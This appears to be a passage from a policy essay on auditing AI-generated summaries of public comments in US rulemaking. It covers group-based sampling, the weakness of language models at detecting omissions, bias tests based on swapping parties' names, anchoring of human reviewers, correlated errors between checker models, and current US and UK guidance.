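The auditor should therefore check a random sample of 60 submissions from each group that the rule affects differently, or all of them if a group has fewer than 60. For ten groups, at two minutes per submission, this takes about 20 hours. Many rules receive so few comments that the auditor can read them all. Marcum and Paine counted 19.77 million published comments on 62,432 US rulemaking dockets, an average of about 317 per docket, and a few enormous dockets raise that average.

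It can be hard to tell which group a commenter belongs to. Thevenard found 4,795 comments filed under "Individual", often only because the sender had left a field blank. He had a model look for explicit evidence of an affiliation, such as "I write on behalf of", and quote it. After checking the results, he moved 1,741 of those comments into a more informative category. He also read a sample of the comments in which the model had found no such evidence. An auditor should still run the general random check, because sampling by group can't target groups that nobody has thought of.

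### Finding what is missing

Fox and colleagues found that language models are poor at detecting omissions. This matters because checking a sample still takes people's time, so agencies will be tempted to ask a second model whether the first one left anything out. The researchers made flawed copies of accurate medical notes by removing, adding or altering a fact, then tested whether a model would score the flawed copy lower than the accurate one. Across eight ways of setting up the check, the success rate was 79 to 94 percent for added or altered facts but only 50 to 63 percent for omissions, where guessing would achieve 50 percent.

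This is probably because an omission leaves no words to examine. Rewording the question and voting among repeated answers did not solve the problem. *AbsenceBench* (2025), an earlier test of whether models notice deleted text, found the task became harder when less text was missing. That is discouraging for rulemaking, where a single lost sentence can be decisive.

Models were better at finding omissions when they first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, but they still missed most of the flawed notes. A single prompt with these steps caught 36.9 percent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent of the complete ones. A system that checked each fact separately caught 24.6 percent and wrongly flagged 2.7 percent.

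They also failed when a fact missing from one part of the note appeared in another. This could easily happen with a draft rule. If the exception for unsafe repairs is missing from the binding text but still appears in the preamble, the software may find it there and pass the draft. The auditor should therefore check the binding text separately from the preamble.

People don't seem to share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors. An auditor can also make the task easier by asking each party, before the model writes anything, to list the ten points that any fair summary of its submission must contain. Someone then checks the summary for each point. The auditor would have to write the lists for submissions from people outside the talks.

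Two newer methods might help to find candidates for a person to review:

- *OmitEHR* (2026) learns from past medical summaries which kinds of sentence doctors usually include, then flags similar sentences that a new summary lacks. In a review of 25 hospital admissions, at least one of two doctors confirmed an average of 5.6 important omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 for a system that relied on a language model throughout. A regulator could train similar software on the comments it answered in past rulemakings, but the software would then repeat the regulator's habits about whom to ignore.
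- Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, change one fact in the source and measure whether the existing summary becomes less probable according to a model. If the probability barely moves, the summary probably doesn't cover that fact. They tested the method on 80 pairs of meeting summaries and found that its results still depend on wording.

An auditor without access to a model's probabilities could try a rougher version of the second method by changing "15 days" to "45 days" in a submission and running the summary again. If nothing in the summary changes, the model has probably left out the deadline.

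### Testing for tilt

Models often give different answers to identical requests, so the auditor should first produce several drafts from the same input. If the auditor then changes the input as a test, the result is meaningful only if the new draft differs from the original drafts more than they differ from one another. The auditor should compare numbers, duties and exceptions, which matter more than phrasing.

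Suppose the factory asks for 30 days to repair a leak, the residents ask for 10, and the model's drafts settle on 24. The auditor swaps the names, so the residents appear to ask for 30 days and the factory for 10. If the drafts now settle on 16, the model is favouring the factory, because both results are four days from the 20-day midpoint, in the direction of the factory's request. If they stay at 24, the names make no difference. The model may still lean towards longer deadlines, or the argument for 30 days may have influenced its drafts more.

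| Test | What a change in the draft suggests | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the parties' names | The model gives weight to who is speaking | A preference for one side's arguments or writing style |
| Shuffle the inputs | The model gives weight to what it reads first or last | Any tilt that stays the same in every order |
| Remove one party's submission | That party's submission affected the draft | Whether it had a fair amount of influence |
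| Repeat with another model | The result depends on the choice of model | Any tilt that both models share |

In the removal test, unlike the others, the warning sign is a draft that doesn't change. If the auditor removes the union's submission and the draft stays the same, the model may not have used the submission. But if the union and the campaigners both asked for a worker on the safety committee, the draft may stay the same because the request is still in the campaigners' submission. The auditor should then remove the request from both submissions and run the model again.

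Swapping the parties' names is easiest when their demands differ only in a number. In a real submission, the factory's maintenance schedule would identify it even after the swap. The auditor can first have someone rewrite both submissions in the same plain style, although the rewriting may introduce its own bias.

The shuffle test will probably find little, given that the DeliberationBank researchers saw no consistent order effect, but it costs almost nothing.

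All four tests can also miss bias in the instructions, because every run uses the same instructions. Having the model write rival drafts, one from each side's own instructions, would help expose that bias.

### Reviewers who see the model's answer first

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tests anchoring more cleanly than the transport department's evaluation, which compared different sets of responses. The researchers recruited 410 people to label excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston. Some worked unaided, while others labelled the same excerpts with a model's suggestions on the screen.

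People who saw suggestions adopted many of them, which changed the overall distribution of labels. When the researchers used these labels as the correct answers, the model's measured accuracy rose significantly. Seeing suggestions also made people more confident in their work, but no faster. In the New York test, people took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. Having people check text without seeing the model's suggestions may therefore take an agency no extra time.

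The simplest safeguard is for the reviewer to read a submission and write down its main point before seeing the model's version. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that people relied less on an AI's advice when they had to decide first. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that users of automated systems overlook problems that the system fails to flag. A reviewer who checks only the submissions that the model marks as doubtful would likewise miss any errors in the rest.

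Reviewers' beliefs about how often the tool errs can also affect how much they check. In simulated reviews for *Counting the Bandages*, 30 percent of drafts contained an error. When the instructions gave the true rate, reviewers looked something up in every review. When the instructions put the rate at 3 percent, reviewers looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 percent of cases. An agency should therefore set a minimum number of checks and avoid telling reviewers how well the tool did last time.

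At least two US agencies, the Department of Housing and Urban Development and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, have used SweetREX, a language-model tool for finding rules to eliminate. Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, reports that staff had to presume the model's recommendations were correct and justify any disagreement in writing. This requirement gives a reviewer with a deadline little reason to disagree. An audit should require written reasons for accepting a critical passage as well as for changing one.

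### Whether one model can check another

A second model is useful as a checker only if it makes different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of r, then:

share that both accept = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

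Suppose one model accepts 10 percent of false claims and the other accepts 5 percent. If their errors were unrelated, both would accept only 5 of every 1,000 false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both would accept about 29, and with a correlation of 0.26, about 22.

Those average correlations, for models from the same family and from different families, come from a version of the test that read the models' internal activity instead of their written answers. In that version, pairing models from different families reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. In another version, the share rose slightly. The study covered 15 open models. More capable models should accept fewer false claims, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more errors in common.

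Adding more models helps less than one might expect. *SynthAVE* (2026) estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

independent votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.36, the study's 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Two judges from different families, with a correlation of 0.34, would be equivalent to about 1.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar result for a panel of nine, which barely beat its best single member on one set of questions and lost to it on two others. Models can also anchor on earlier judgements, according to *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), so a checking model shouldn't see the first model's score.

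Gorbett and colleagues suggest an easy test that doesn't require the auditor to know the correct answers. The auditor gives both models a claim and its opposite, such as "the union accepts the 15-day deadline" and "the union does not accept the 15-day deadline". If both models accept both claims, each has certainly made a mistake. For models' written answers, this test exposed between 30 and 78 percent of the false claims that both had accepted. It missed the rest because at least one model had also rejected the true claim, which made its answers look consistent.

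A second model is best used for narrow questions, such as whether a quotation appears in a submission or whether a listed point appears in the draft. People should decide whether the quotation supports the claim and whether an omission matters.

### Choosing the auditor

The agency, the software company and the mediator should not audit the text alone, because the agency is a party to the negotiation, the company wants its product to pass, and the mediator may have written the model's instructions. Bicakci's design for grants assigns the audit to an independent body that can also act for an applicant who challenges a result. In a negotiated rulemaking, the agency could pay for an auditor whom all the parties choose, with a fee that doesn't depend on the outcome.

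The auditor needs someone who knows the industry, because a statistician may not realise that a sentence about detection limits could cause the rule to fail. Whoever checks the parties' private profiles must accept the same confidentiality terms as the mediator. The public consultation summary contains nothing confidential, so a university or a campaign group could check it independently if the agency publishes the submissions.

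### Corrections and publication

Each party then corrects the text's account of its own views, but not of anyone else's. Parties could use this to improve their position while claiming to fix a mistake, so every correction should cite the party's original submission or be labeled as a change of mind. If the mediator rejects a correction, the party's version should appear next to the disputed passage.

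People outside the talks need a way to object too. The agency could publish a page where anyone can enter a submission's number and see which passages of the summary cite it. In Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*, Beth Simone Noveck argues that people should be able to contest how an AI summary represents them, and that summaries should preserve disagreement and show how they affected the decision.

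If the model redrafts the text after corrections, the auditor has to repeat the relevant tests on a fresh sample, because the redraft can introduce errors into passages that were correct. Correcting one sentence by hand leaves the auditor less to retest.

The agency should publish the audit results before anyone relies on the text. For the consultation above, the report would include both "all submissions: 300 checked, 3 errors" and "small refiners: 60 checked, 30 errors", because "ninety-nine percent accurate" alone would hide the high error rate for small refiners. It would also list failed attempts, rejected corrections and the results of the tilt tests.

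### What official guidance requires

US federal rules on AI focus on uses that agencies class as "high-impact". A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires agencies to test these systems before use, assess their effects and provide human oversight. Agencies largely decide for themselves whether a comment summary qualifies. The EPA doesn't class its regulatory uses of AI as high-impact, although National Law Review notes that they can have direct regulatory consequences.

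*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* reports that agencies' inventories of their AI uses include tools that sort public comments and a Treasury tool that identifies rules to rescind and drafts regulatory documents, but that the inventories don't show how a tool affected a particular rule. Lee reported that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already analyses comments with generative AI.

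Under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, government departments publish a more detailed record for each tool in scope, explaining what it does, what data it uses, how staff oversee it and what risks it poses. This partly covers the second step of the audit. But the record describes the tool in general, and the standard doesn't require departments to trace the claims in one consultation's summary, check small groups separately or let respondents correct the summary.

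ACUS may come closest to setting standards for comment summaries. Nextgov's *Conference to advise agencies on e-rulemaking* (2011) reported that ACUS was considering a recommendation that agencies look into software for organising comments. ACUS's *Statement #20 Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) identifies issues for agencies to consider when they adopt AI. A 2021 recommendation in ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendations* covers mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. None of these sets an error rate or a test for omissions.

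In April 2026, ACUS began looking for consultants to study how agencies process public comments. According to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026), the study will cover how agencies receive, analyse and respond to comments, including how they buy and use AI tools. The consultants will help write recommendations and take part in a full ACUS meeting in December 2027 or June 2028. Agencies will probably go on choosing their own checks until then, and they can continue to do so afterwards because the recommendations won't be binding.

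ACUS requested comments on the project on 26 October 2026 (Federal Register number 2026-21742). It is accepting suggestions until 28 December, according to PolicyRisk's *ACUS Assembly to Debate Four New Recommendations* (2026). The cheapest proposal, that agencies report error rates separately for each affected group, might also be the most useful.
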